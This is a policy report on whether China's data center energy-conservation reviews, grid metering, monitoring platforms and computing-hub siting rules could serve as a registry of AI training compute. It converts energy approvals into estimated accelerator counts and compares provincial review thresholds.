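# Chinese data center permits, energy approvals and hub siting as a registry of AI compute

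## What a compute registry is and who in China holds the records

China regulates large data centers mainly as users of energy. Developers must get a project's planned energy use approved before construction starts. Officials limit how much electricity a site may use for cooling and other overhead, and state-owned grid companies meter what each site draws. Planners in Beijing steer new sites toward eight regions called national computing hubs. The rules aim to save energy and to put data centers near the wind and solar power in the west. They have also produced many records about the buildings where Chinese companies train AI models. If Beijing decided to limit large AI training, could it use those records to find the machines?

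A compute registry is a maintained record of where AI computing hardware is, how much there is and who runs it. China has no law that creates one under this name. The idea comes from research on how governments could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require anyone who owns more than a set amount of AI hardware to declare it to domestic authorities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a registry in which data center operators tell a central regulator which chips they own and where the chips are.

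The chips are AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend line, designed for training and running AI models. A training cluster is a large number of accelerators on a fast network, all working on one model. Chinese officials measure clusters in "cards", meaning individual accelerators, and consider a cluster large at 10,000 cards. China had 52 facilities above that size in mid-2026, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026), and the current five-year plan for the sector calls for some clusters of 100,000 cards or more.

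Official texts also use "data center clusters" to mean ten areas inside the hubs. Large data centers are meant to go in these areas, which are better called designated data center zones. Uptime Institute's *China* (2025) counts about 42 separate data centers, built or planned, in the zone at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

### What a registry has to record

Keeping a useful registry means locating each site, measuring the computing hardware inside, identifying the owner and the user, and keeping the records current.

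Locating sites is the easiest of the four, at least for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. A government with its own building and power records is better placed to find sites than a foreign satellite operator.

Measuring the hardware is harder, because a hall of ordinary web servers can draw as much power as a hall of accelerators. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that more than 80% of data center electricity goes to non-AI work. Most sites on a list of data centers therefore have nothing to do with AI training.

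One company may own the building, another the accelerators, and a third may rent the accelerators to train a model. A cap on training would have to apply to the third company, whose name may appear on neither the building permit nor the electricity bill. Outside researchers struggle even to identify who owns the accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, and could attribute another 1.12 million to China but not to a specific company.

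A registry must also stay current. China's AI computing capacity grew 146% in the year to September 2026, according to a Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announcement reported by the state news agency Xinhua in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026). A complete list from September 2025 would therefore have missed about three-fifths of the capacity in place a year later. Permits are poorly suited to tracking this growth because they describe what a developer planned to install when it applied.

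All four jobs concern knowledge. The power to cap compute is separate, so Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement out of their study of verification. A local official can refuse a power-hungry project without knowing which chips it would use, and a ministry could hold a complete inventory but have no legal authority to shut anything down. Owning chips is also different from misusing them. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, borrows the terms "completeness" and "correctness" from arms control. Completeness means accounting for every chip that could train a model, and correctness means confirming that the chips do what their owners declared. A registry helps establish completeness, but a limit on the size of training runs, rather than on hardware, would also require some way to establish correctness.

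For international agreements, Scher and Thiergart think it is better to track chips from the factory onward than to start from buildings and electricity. Few factories can make the chips, and a state that wanted to cheat could spread one training run over many modest sites, for instance 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each instead of one with 100,000. Scher and Thiergart say a focus on data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, where the regulated companies are less able and less motivated to hide capacity. The case for using China's existing records rests largely on that point. This weakens the case, because companies that declare their capacity freely today would have a new reason to conceal it once a cap was in force.

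### From electricity to accelerators

China's records are richest in energy figures, so most attempts to find accelerators in them come down to one conversion. It needs three units.

A megawatt (MW) is a unit for the rate of electricity use. The average American home draws about 1.2 kilowatts, so 10 MW is enough for about 8,000 homes.

Power-usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A value of 1.0 would mean no overhead. At 1.2, cooling, power conversion and lighting use a fifth as much electricity as the computing equipment. China's ultra-large facilities averaged 1.34 at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

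Chinese energy approvals express a project's total yearly energy use in tonnes of coal equivalent (tce). The direct conversion counts the energy in the electricity but not the fuel burned to generate it. At that rate, one kilowatt-hour equals 0.1229 kg of coal equivalent, so a thousand tce is about 8.14 million kilowatt-hours, or a steady load of just under 1 MW for a year.

The number of accelerators follows from the power:

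number of accelerators = average facility power ÷ (PUE × power per accelerator)

The last term has to include each accelerator's share of the server and the network. Nvidia's H100, which researchers commonly use as a yardstick, draws up to 700 watts by itself. But Parshall notes that an eight-chip H100 server is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 per chip, and network switches and storage raise the figure to perhaps 1.4. A facility that averages 10 MW with a PUE of 1.2 would therefore hold about 6,000 accelerators (10,000 kilowatts divided by 1.2 × 1.4). It would use 87.6 million kilowatt-hours a year, which an energy review would record as roughly 10,800 tce. By the same formula, a 10,000-card cluster needs about 17 MW.

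Using the average PUE of 1.34 instead of 1.2 lowers the count only to about 5,300. The power assumed per accelerator matters more. Parshall finds that real jobs run at around 80% of a server's rating, or about 1 kilowatt per H100, which would raise the count to 8,300. Koopmanschap and Barten use a round figure of 10,000 H100s for 10 MW. The same meter reading could therefore mean anywhere from 6,000 to 10,000 chips, even if no one is trying to deceive.

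The type of chip is a bigger problem. By Parshall's figures, a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips is rated at about 14.3 kilowatts and has the computing power of 18 H100s. On server ratings alone, a 10 MW site at a PUE of 1.2 could hold about 6,500 H100s, or about 4,700 B200s with the computing power of some 10,500 H100s. A regulator with only the electricity bill could not tell these two sites apart, though one has about 60% more computing power than the other.

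The formula also assumes that everything in the building is an accelerator and that all of it is switched on. It therefore gives too high a count where ordinary servers share the site, and underestimates what the owner has installed where halls are idle. Idle capacity is large enough to matter, since MIIT put the overall utilization of the country's computing facilities at 71.4% in mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026).

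### How much there is to register

The National Data Administration (NDA), which coordinates the hubs, publishes the fullest national account. *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026) summarizes its report for 2025, which gives 1.59 million PFLOPS of "intelligent computing" capacity, 42 clusters of 10,000 cards or more, and over 13.73 million standard racks in use. One PFLOPS is a million billion calculations per second. The NDA states the total at FP16, meaning calculations on 16-bit numbers. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a total at that precision would be about twice as large for the same chips. At 16 bits an H100 manages just under 1 PFLOPS, so the national total at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s. The actual number of chips was probably higher, since many accelerators in China are slower.

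The rack count covers all data centers, not just AI ones. A standard rack is an accounting unit of 2.5 kilowatts of equipment power, so 13.73 million of them represent about 34 gigawatts of capacity. Supplying 1.6 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each would take a little over 2 gigawatts. Even if the typical chip in China needed three times as much power for the same work, accelerators would account for about a fifth of the racks. This rough calculation agrees with Scher and Thiergart's estimate. It also means that anyone searching energy files for training clusters would have to discard most of what they found.

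The totals have since grown fast. MIIT reported 2,185 EFLOPS for the end of June 2026 and 2,592 for the end of September. The NDA reported 2.45 million PFLOPS, or 2,450 EFLOPS, for the end of July, with more than 85% of it in the eight hubs and three zones for joint planning of computing and power (高 and 向, 2026, *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*). Linear interpolation between MIIT's two figures gives about 2,320 EFLOPS for the end of July, some 5% below the NDA's number. The small gap suggests that the two agencies count much the same machines but do not work from one list.

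Estimates of total electricity use are even less settled. *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Yuan, 2025) cites an International Energy Agency estimate of 100 terawatt-hours for 2024 and Chinese government figures of 150 to 200 terawatt-hours for 2025. Growth alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Who holds the records

Four central agencies and the grid companies hold most of the relevant information. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, sets the rules for energy reviews and oversees the National Data Administration (NDA).

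| Body | What it can see | Stage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDRC and local development and reform commissions | A project's site, developer, planned yearly energy use and efficiency | Before construction | County, city, province or Beijing, depending on project size |
| MIIT and local industry departments | Energy use and PUE at sites under inspection; computing capacity and utilization | Operation | Local inspectors; national totals at the ministry |
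| NDA and local data bureaus | Capacity on its national monitoring platform; totals for the hubs | Operation | Mainly national |
| National Energy Administration and local energy bureaus | Power planning; electricity use by sector and region | Planning and operation | National and provincial |
| Grid companies | Connection address, account holder, requested capacity, metered use | From the connection request onward | State-owned companies with provincial and local branches |

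The energy reviews and grid accounts are most useful for locating data centers. They also name a responsible company, though this will often be the landlord. But the review files are spread across different levels of government. Zhejiang Province's *浙江省固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法*, the eastern province's draft rules for applying the national system, would divide reviews among county, city, provincial and national offices according to a project's energy use. To assemble a national list, Beijing would have to collect files from many local offices that have never needed to compare them.

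National energy statistics, by contrast, are in one place but are too coarse to identify individual data centers. They show, for example, that electricity use by internet data services rose 44% in the first quarter of 2026, against 5.2% for the whole economy, according to Dialogue Earth's *China includes AI and computing infrastructure in latest energy plans*.

MIIT and the NDA come closest to measuring the hardware itself. According to *工业和信息化部:全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作* (王 and 孙, 2026), MIIT wants automatic data on computing resources from all 31 provincial-level regions and major operators by the end of 2026. The NDA already has a monitoring platform, but it has not kept up with construction. In March 2026 it had connected 1.37 million PFLOPS, about 72% of the national total, based on figures in CGTN (2026). By the end of July the connected capacity had risen to 1.45 million PFLOPS, but the national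 total had risen to 2.45 million, so the share fell to 59%. The capacity outside the platform was equal to about a million H100s.

One MIIT program, which aims to link computing centers into a common market, issues something like registration numbers. Operators obtain unique identifier codes from a national node, according to *关于组织开展国家算力互联互通行业节点建设的通知* (2026), by the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization and the Shanghai Communications Administration. The program's founding document, the *算力互联互通行动计划* (an action plan for computing interconnection), limits the codes to "public" computing resources. This seems to exclude the accelerators a company keeps for training its own models, which a cap would most need to cover.

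Nobody in the table is responsible for recording who uses a given cluster or what they train on it. China's file of generative AI services, which had 748 entries at the end of 2025 according to CCPIT, covers products and their providers, not machines. People in the industry also doubt that officials know of every site. *Current Development and related policies of energy efficiency in China's data centres*, a presentation by Lv for a Chinese industry association, lists the unchecked growth of "invisible data centres" among the sector's main risks, along with weak regulatory mechanisms.

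## Energy-conservation review: how a data center gets approved

Developers need to pass an energy-conservation review before construction. The review covers nearly every kind of fixed-asset investment project, and its forms suit steel mills better than data centers. It still gives the government a file on almost every large data center before any accelerators arrive.

The NDRC's Order No. 31 has governed the review since September 1, 2025. It makes approval a condition for construction, completion and operation, according to the UN Environment Programme's summary, *Decree of the National Development and Reform Commission*. Provinces write their own rules for applying the order. Inner Mongolia's rules, the *内蒙古自治区固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法* (2025), took effect on the same day and are a good example because the region contains the large data center zone at Horinger.

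If a developer built a hall there for 10,000 H100s, the cluster would need roughly 17 MW and the site would use about 18,000 tonnes of coal equivalent (tce) a year.

### Which office reviews the project

A project's planned energy use determines which level of government reviews it. In Inner Mongolia, county offices review projects that use at least 1,000 tce a year, which for a data center is an average draw of 0.93 MW, or about 550 H100s. Prefectures take over at 5,000 tce (4.6 MW, about 2,800 H100s) and the regional government at 10,000 tce (9.3 MW, about 5,500 H100s). The 18,000 tce project would go to the regional office in Hohhot. Below 1,000 tce, a developer only fills in a declaration form.

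Other provinces divide review authority differently, though Shaanxi's implementing rules (2025) largely match Inner Mongolia's. Xinjiang's draft rules (2026) would make the prefecture, rather than the county, the lowest level of review. Draft rules from the Beijing Development and Reform Commission (2025) would have the city government review every project of 5,000 tce or more. Zhejiang's draft would instead have cities review projects of 10,000 to 50,000 tce, which are formally the province's responsibility.

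| Planned energy per year | Average power | Inner Mongolia | Shaanxi | Xinjiang (draft) | Beijing (draft) | Zhejiang (2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 5,000 tce | 0.93 to 4.6 MW | County | County | Prefecture | District | County |
| 5,000 to 10,000 tce | 4.6 to 9.3 MW | Prefecture | City | Prefecture | Municipality | City |
| 10,000 to 50,000 tce | 9.3 to 46 MW | Region | Province | Region | Municipality | City, on the province's behalf |
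| Above 50,000 tce | Above 46 MW | Region | Province | Region | Municipality | Province |

The Zhejiang delegation would cover most clusters that Chinese officials would call large, since its range of 9.3 to 46 MW corresponds to roughly 5,500 to 28,000 H100s. Under the draft, a city office would review a 10,000-card cluster and send the province a copy of its decision. Zhejiang's final rules took effect on August 1, 2026. UNEP's *Enforcement Measures of Zhejiang Province for Energy Conservation Examination* confirms that the rules split the work among national, provincial, municipal and county bodies, but does not mention the delegation.

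The national thresholds have also changed. The rules in force before 2023 sent every project above 5,000 tce to the province for review. The NDRC's *固定资产投资项目节能审查办法* (2023), the version that Order 31 replaced, doubled that threshold to 10,000 tce. It exempted only projects that used less than 1,000 tce of energy and less than 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. Because 5 million kilowatt-hours is about 615 tce, data centers reached the electricity limit first. Any site drawing more than 0.57 MW on average, enough for about 340 H100s, needed a review.

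Order 31 dropped the electricity test. The exemption now covers projects below 1,000 tce that also burn less than 1,000 tonnes of coal, according to *Carbon evaluation added to energy reviews for investment projects*, a summary by the German-funded program Climate Cooperation China. The provincial rules use the same wording. A data center that buys its power from the grid burns no coal on site, so only the tce limit matters. New sites between 0.57 and 0.93 MW therefore no longer need review. This makes a registry slightly less complete, since each of these sites would hold only about 340 to 550 H100s.

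### Which projects go to the NDRC

Under the 2023 rules, provincial and lower-level governments carried out every energy review, even for projects that the NDRC had to approve on other grounds. Order 31 makes the NDRC responsible for reviewing projects in "key fields" that use 500,000 tce or more a year.

It is unsettled whether data centers count as a key field. Inner Mongolia's rules leave the list of industries to separate NDRC policy, and Xinjiang's draft still did so in July 2026, ten months after Order 31 took effect. When the order came out, China Policy's *carbon emissions to be included in energy conservation review system* (2025) reported that more detailed procedures would follow.

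Older lists suggest that data centers could be included. S&P Global (2021) reported that an NDRC plan for key industries named them alongside oil refining, steel and cement. Official opinions on "key areas" from the same month also included an efficiency target for data centers, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. In May 2026 MIIT, a different ministry, put computing facilities on its list of key industries for energy inspections, according to Dialogue Earth's *China calls for supervision of energy use and emissions in AI infrastructure*, but that list serves a different purpose.

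Other evidence points toward heavy industry. The commodities firm Mysteel, in *Carbon emission targets to be a hard stop for new project approvals* (2025), expected the new rules to make approval harder for steel, chemicals, cement and nonferrous metals projects. A later national plan sets numerical targets for the end of 2028. Those listed in Allen & Gledhill's *China launches three-year action plan to accelerate energy efficiency and carbon reduction* cover eight heavy industries and coal power, but not data centers. Unless the NDRC's list names data centers, provincial offices review even the largest ones.

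The electrical load that corresponds to the 500,000 tce line also depends on how officials convert electricity into coal. The lower tiers all use the direct conversion of 0.1229 kg per kilowatt-hour, which would put the line at a steady load of about 460 MW. The alternative, which Chinese rules call the equivalent value, counts the fuel a power station burns to produce the electricity. That is roughly 0.3 kg per kilowatt-hour, which would put the line at about 190 MW.

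To decide whether a project needs NDRC review, Inner Mongolia's rules require officials to use whichever conversion gives the higher total. For a data center running on grid power, that is the equivalent value, so the threshold is 190 MW. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would fall just below it, at 168 MW with a PUE of 1.2 or 188 MW with a PUE of 1.34, the average for China's ultra-large facilities. The same number of Nvidia's B200s would exceed it, at about 215 MW on server ratings alone. So even if data centers are a key field, the NDRC would review only the very largest clusters, and whether a cluster is reviewed could depend on its chips.

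### From filing to decision

A developer first registers the project on the online project-approval platform, a government website that handles all kinds of investment projects and gives each one a code. Private projects often need only a filing, meaning that officials record the plan without judging its merits. The code links the filing to later permits.

The energy report comes next. Inner Mongolia requires it to cover:

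- the project itself, and the laws and standards behind the analysis
- the site layout, production process, energy-using equipment and energy meters, with a comparison of alternatives
- yearly energy use in total and by source, including renewables and how the developer will secure them
- energy use per unit of product and per yuan of value added, compared with national standards and leading Chinese competitors
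- carbon emissions
- planned measures to save energy and cut carbon
- the effect on the local government's energy and carbon targets

Developers can write the report themselves or hire a firm. Either way, they sign a promise that the report is true, lawful and complete. They must not split a project to avoid review.

For the 10,000-card hall, the developer would upload the report, the filing document and the signed promise to the region's version of the platform. The prefecture's review office would send a request and preliminary opinion at the same time. Regional officials have three working days to ask for anything missing. They must then hire an outside institution to appraise the report. The institution has seven working days, not counting the time the developer spends on revisions. The deadline for a decision is 12 working days, with 10 more for complicated cases. The developer pays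 nothing for the review.

Since the government hires the appraisers, they have some independence from the developer. Xinjiang's draft also bars the firm that wrote a report from appraising it. The Beijing Development and Reform Commission would normally require a panel of at least five experts with senior professional titles. But an appraiser with seven days and a set of documents can do little more than check whether the listed equipment's energy use adds up to the total, and would have much more trouble telling whether the developer intends to install that equipment.

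Officials check that the report complies with energy law and mandatory efficiency standards for equipment, and that the developer's calculations are sound. Data centers face extra tests under the *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划* (2024), a national action plan for greener data centers. The plan sets PUE ceilings for new sites, requires servers that meet a national energy-saving grade and makes the developer's planned use of renewable power an important part of the review. It also directs local governments to speed up energy reviews for AI computing centers in the national plan for major AI capacity. This puts pressure on reviewers to move fastest on some of the projects that a compute registry would most need to describe well.

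Order 31 added a carbon evaluation to the review. Every project that the NDRC reviews must have one, but local offices need to carry one out only for high-emission projects that could put local targets at risk, according to LexisNexis' *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025). The evaluation adds little to a registry, because a data center's emissions come mostly from the electricity it buys, and the report already states how much electricity that is.

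Smaller projects in Inner Mongolia can replace the individual energy review with a signed commitment if they are in an industrial park that has passed a review for its whole area. This option is not open to projects at the regional or national tier, so the 10,000-card hall would need a full review wherever in the region it stood.

### Construction and the acceptance check

The provinces define when construction starts. In Shaanxi, it starts with the first digging for permanent works, not with leveling the ground, laying temporary roads or bringing water and electricity to the site. Xinjiang's draft is stricter about preparation. It bars grid companies from connecting a project that has failed or skipped its review, and bars banks from lending to it.

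For AI, the more important case is a project with no construction, because a company can fill an existing building with accelerators. Shaanxi covers projects that consist only of equipment purchases and treats them as started once the equipment is on site and installation begins. Xinjiang would apply a similar test to any project without building work. Installing a new cluster in an existing data hall could therefore require advance approval, depending on whether local officials treat the installation as a separate investment project or as ordinary business inside a building they have already approved.

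Once the site is ready, someone has to check that it matches the report. In Inner Mongolia this acceptance check must take place before the site goes into use or, if it needs a trial run, within six months of the start of the trial. It covers the production process, energy-using equipment, energy-saving technology and meters. If the developer builds in phases, each phase needs its own check. The developer also writes a self-inspection report and sends it to energy officials within 20 working days.

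Acceptance is probably the most useful step for a registry, because the file then describes equipment that exists rather than equipment the developer plans to buy. How reliable the file is depends on who checks the site. In Shaanxi, officials do this only for projects that the NDRC reviewed and for provincially reviewed projects above 100,000 tce, which for a data center means about 93 MW, or some 55,000 H100s. Other developers do the check themselves or hire a third party, then file the result. Under Xinjiang's draft, prefecture officials would bring in a technical institution and issue the acceptance report for projects that the region reviews. A Shaanxi file on a 10,000-card cluster could therefore rely entirely on what the developer reported, while a Xinjiang file would include at least one official check of the finished site.

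### Changes, overruns and penalties

Developers must report major changes to their plans during construction. In Inner Mongolia, these include changes to the developer, site, scale, main production equipment, energy-using equipment, technical process or main product. The review office then either accepts the change or starts a new review. The 2023 rules had a shorter list that omitted changes of developer, so developers' names should be more up to date under the current version.

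Replacing the accelerators in an AI data center may count as a major change. The servers are the main energy-using equipment, so on a literal reading a switch from H100s to B200s would need the review office's consent. But the rules do not specify how much of the equipment has to change before a change counts as major. They seem written for plants whose furnaces and boilers last for decades, whereas a data center tenant may replace its machines every few years. A landlord who never listed the tenant's servers would also have little to amend.

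Approvals expire if construction has not begun within two years. The 2023 rules also required a new review when completion slipped more than two years past the planned date. The Beijing Development and Reform Commission keeps that requirement in its draft, but Inner Mongolia, Shaanxi and Xinjiang do not. A list compiled from approvals alone would therefore include sites that nobody built and others that have stood half finished for years. Officials would have to match it against acceptance reports to find the data centers that are running.

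The 10% overrun rule is the main link between a site's approval and its later electricity use. If a site's actual yearly energy use or carbon emissions exceed the approved level by 10%, Inner Mongolia treats it as a failure to carry out the approval and orders the developer to correct it by a deadline. Under the 2023 rules, the developer instead had to apply for a change, which might end in approval of the higher figure.

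The overrun rule is a loose check on computing power. A site approved for an average of 100 MW can add almost 10 MW without breaking the rule, enough for nearly 6,000 more H100s. Data centers also tend to fill up slowly, so a developer who got approval for a full building may have years of spare allowance. An owner could also replace H100s with B200s and get more computing power from the same electricity without exceeding any energy limit.

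The penalties rely more on stopping work than on fines. When a developer builds or operates without approval, local energy officials in Inner Mongolia order it to stop and fix the problem by a deadline. If it cannot or will not comply, they can ask the local government to close the site. A developer who won approval by splitting a project or submitting false documents loses the approval and faces the same penalties. Officials also publish violations on the government's credit website, and several agencies jointly sanction the worst offenders.

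Inner Mongolia's rules don't specify the size of fines on developers, but the 2023 rules set fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) for building without a review, and 30,000 to 50,000 yuan for skipping or failing the acceptance check. These fines are tiny compared with the cost of even a small AI data center. A stop order is a more serious threat because idle accelerators lose value quickly.

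A developer caught building without approval does not have to start again. In Inner Mongolia, once officials are satisfied with the corrections, they issue a certificate instead of a review opinion. This is a reasonable way to deal with a finished building, but anyone searching only for approvals would miss the sites that skipped the review, which are the ones a regulator would most want to know about. A full search would have to include the certificates.

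It is hard to judge how often developers break these rules. An NDRC official cited by China Policy said problems with supervision during and after construction were one reason for the new order.

### What the file contains

The finished file for the 10,000-card hall would list the developer, location, building scale, main equipment and planned energy use. Even the short declaration form for exempt projects in Inner Mongolia requires the company's registration number, project code, investment, start and completion dates, and main energy-using equipment. Shaanxi also requires the project's industry and industry code, so an official could start looking for all the province's data centers with a simple search, provided developers had coded their projects correctly.

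A developer does not have to state in the file which chips the site will hold. The general rules call for information on energy-using equipment, which it could provide by listing the number of racks, the power per rack and the specifications of the cooling plant. The 2024 action plan creates pressure for more detail, because reviewers need some information about a server to check its efficiency grade. A company building for its own use can supply this, but a landlord renting out space often cannot, because the tenants may not have signed a lease or ordered hardware by the time of the review.

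The report does not cover the tenant or the workload. High power per rack would suggest AI use, since AI servers need far more power than ordinary ones, but the file would not show whose model was running.

The report has to state energy use per unit of product, which is simple for a steelmaker but awkward for a data center. The 2024 action plan calls for new standards on energy use per unit of computing power. If reviewers eventually adopted such a measure, developers would have to declare how much computing they expected from their electricity. Officials could then tell a hall of accelerators from a hall of web servers without guessing at the chips from the power.

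Phased construction makes the files harder to use, because one campus can appear as several projects. Under Xinjiang's draft, a developer may submit separate reports for phases that will not start within two years. This is often sensible, but no single file then gives the size of the whole campus, so someone would have to add up the phases by owner and address.

### What the public can see

Most of this material is on government platforms. The energy reports, appraisals and acceptance reports go through the provincial approval platforms, and developers whose projects the NDRC reviews also apply through the national platform and the NDRC's website. The Beijing Development and Reform Commission would require appraisers and experts to keep any non-public information in a report secret.

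The public learns about reviews through brief notices. Shaanxi requires review offices to publish information about each review within seven working days of the decision. Zhejiang's draft would instead require the notice to be posted for at least five working days before the decision, so that people could object. It exempts projects that the law keeps confidential.

The Beijing Development and Reform Commission's spot-check results for the fourth quarter of 2025, *北京市发展和改革委员会2025年第四季度固定资产投资项目节能审查双随机执法检查结果*, list each project and the company responsible. They include the second phase of a computing park in Fangshan, which belongs to 北京中联云天数据科技有限公司, and the second phase of a cloud data center owned by 汇天网络科技有限公司. Inspectors checked both on December 2, 2025, and found no violations. Because the checks were online, they are better evidence that the paperwork was in order than that anyone had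 looked at the machines. The table gives no energy use or capacity for either site, but an outside researcher can use it to match a named company to a named data center.

Inner Mongolia also runs an internal digital platform for resource conservation. The region's rules require energy officials at every level to enter the projects they have approved and to regularly collect figures on the energy use, efficiency and carbon emissions of those in operation. Prefectures report to the regional government. The 2023 rules required provinces to send the same kinds of information to the NDRC, and UNEP says Order 31 includes reporting obligations. For data centers above the review threshold, this platform is the closest thing to a compute registry in the review system, because it should hold both the energy use that officials approved and the energy each site later used.

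## Steering data centers into the national computing hubs

Since 2022, China's central government has steered large data centers toward eight national computing hubs under a program called East Data West Computing. The original idea was to process data from the crowded eastern cities in the west, where land and power are cheap. An official searching the energy-review files for AI clusters could start with these hubs, and the more closely developers follow the policy, the fewer other places the official would have to search.

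### Eight hubs and ten zones

The NDRC and three other agencies set out the program in *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案* (2021), an implementation plan for the computing hubs. The plan names the hubs and calls for grouping their large data centers in designated zones. Initially, a hub that crossed provincial borders could normally have up to two zones, and a hub within one province could have one. The government approved ten zones in February 2022.

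The state broadcaster CCTV described the hubs' different roles in *算力网加速织就 八大枢纽各展所长* (2026) and reported on new construction a few days later.

| Hub | Designated data center zones | Main task or attraction |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Serves Beijing, with a one-way network delay under 2 milliseconds |
| Yangtze River Delta | Wuhu; a demonstration zone where Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang meet | Sells several kinds of computing to local industry |
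| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | Processes data from Hong Kong and Macao and sends back the results |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu; Chongqing | Serves the southwest's big cities and sends some training work to Xinjiang |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Hydropower, a mild climate and an early start |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Cheap wind power and cold air |
| Gansu | Qingyang | A center with over 12,000 standard racks is about to open for training and running large models |
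| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Solar and wind power, and a cool, dry climate |

The main argument for moving data centers west is cost. Electricity makes up 60% to 70% of a data center's operating costs, according to industry estimates in Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026). The west has plenty of wind, sun and land but few local customers. In 2023 about 80% of the data centers in use were still in or around the rich, populous cities where demand was highest, according to *"东数"真正"西算"还要过几关* (2023), an article on the program's early difficulties. An official quoted by China's State Council in 2022 also described the program as a way to use more of the west's renewable energy.

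Distance adds delay, so the 2021 plan divides the work by urgency. Data centers inside cities should normally respond within 10 milliseconds, and those in the zones within 20. The four western hubs (Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia) take work that can wait, such as offline analysis and backup storage.

The plan predates the boom in large language models and mentions AI only in connection with inference (running a finished model). But training also suits the west, because the accelerators in a cluster need fast links to one another, not to the model's future users. An expert quoted in Hunan Provincial Government's *China Steps up Efforts to Build Integrated Nationwide Computing Power Network* (2026) groups large-model training with film rendering as work that can wait. This helps a registry, because the work a cap would target is among the easiest to send to a few remote sites.

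### How officials steer developers

The main national rules are in the 2024 action plan for greener data centers. They rely more on targets and incentives than on bans.

The first rule is that new large and ultra-large data centers should go in the zones "as a priority". Officials call this a rigid constraint, but the plan sets no penalty for building elsewhere. Most of the pressure to build in the zones comes from the provinces. Under Inner Mongolia's *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024), a set of measures to support the Horinger zone, developers should "in principle" put any new data center of 3,000 standard racks or more there. That is 7.5 MW of equipment, or about 5,400 H100s, so the rule would cover a 10,000-card cluster. Officials apply it through informal guidance, and a developer who builds elsewhere loses access to the region's support policies, so in practice the rule is an incentive.

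Gansu's incentives are stronger. Its *关于支持全国一体化算力网络国家枢纽节点(甘肃)建设运营的若干措施* (2022) bars city and county governments, again "in principle", from offering land, budget or tax favors to new data centers outside the Qingyang zone. Qingyang offered discounted land, a 15% corporate income tax rate for qualifying companies and, until the end of 2025, an exemption from the part of the electricity bill based on a site's capacity.

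The province also gives projects in the Qingyang zone priority for energy quotas, the allowances that local governments use to keep energy consumption within their targets. Projects elsewhere in Gansu depend on whatever quota their local government can spare. The quota may matter more than the tax rate to a developer who needs tens of megawatts.

The second measure is a target for hub regions to receive more than 60% of all new computing capacity by the end of 2025. The government had already announced this goal in late 2023, as Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) reported. The target does not bind individual companies. It also covers whole hub regions, including the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou where developers were already building, so the country could have met it without moving any work west.

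The third measure comes closest to a ban. If a city's data centers have been running for at least a year and are less than half full overall, officials should not "in principle" plan new zones or large data centers there, which leaves room for exceptions. The rule restricts the officials who plan and approve projects and contains no penalties for companies.

Officials measure how full a data center is by dividing its racks in use by its total racks, according to a Beijing city government glossary. This is a poor measure of AI computing. A rack of idle accelerators counts as in use, and an old hall with hundreds of empty low-power racks could lower the figure for a city that has no room for a modern training cluster. Still, a city that applies the rule properly has to count the racks in all its established data centers, and a registry could use that count.

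The fourth measure is a goal for new data centers in the hubs to get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources. The goal was originally set for the end of 2025. In March 2025 an NDA official said the agency would "strive" to meet it and then go higher, according to *推动算力电力协同 提升数据中心绿电使用比例* (齐, 2025). The energy review gives the target some force over individual projects. The action plan does not make 80% a condition of approval, though Inner Mongolia's measures treat it as a minimum.

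A data center can reach an 80% green share without a nearby wind farm, since the government encourages operators to buy renewable power or tradable certificates. The share is therefore weak evidence of where a site's power comes from. But officials need the site's total electricity use to calculate it, and the NDA official promised a proper accounting system and regular monitoring. This could give the agency a second set of energy figures to compare with the review files.

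### Where the capacity went

By the end of March 2026, the eight hubs had more than 80% of the country's AI computing capacity, according to an article republished by the Hunan Provincial Government. The July figure of more than 85% also includes the three zones for joint planning of computing and power, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Officials do not appear to have published the hubs' share of new capacity, which is needed to check whether they met the 60% target, but other figures give a minimum for a slightly later period. MIIT's growth figures imply that China had about 1,050 EFLOPS of AI capacity in September 2025. By the end of July 2026 it had 2,450, of which at least 2,080 was in the hubs and the three zones, based on the NDA figures reported by 高 and 向. Even if all of the September capacity was already in those areas, they must have received about 1,030 of the 1,400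 EFLOPS added since, or 74%. This is approximate because the two agencies count slightly differently, but it is well above 60%.

Electricity use also suggests that data centers are concentrating in the hubs. The hubs' use grew by an average of 39.5% a year over the last three years, according to National Energy Administration figures in *算力用电创新高* (陈, 2026). Electricity use by all China's data centers doubled in the five years to 2024, or about 15% a year, according to figures from a government research institute cited by Xinhua. The gap is too large for the difference in periods to explain all of it.

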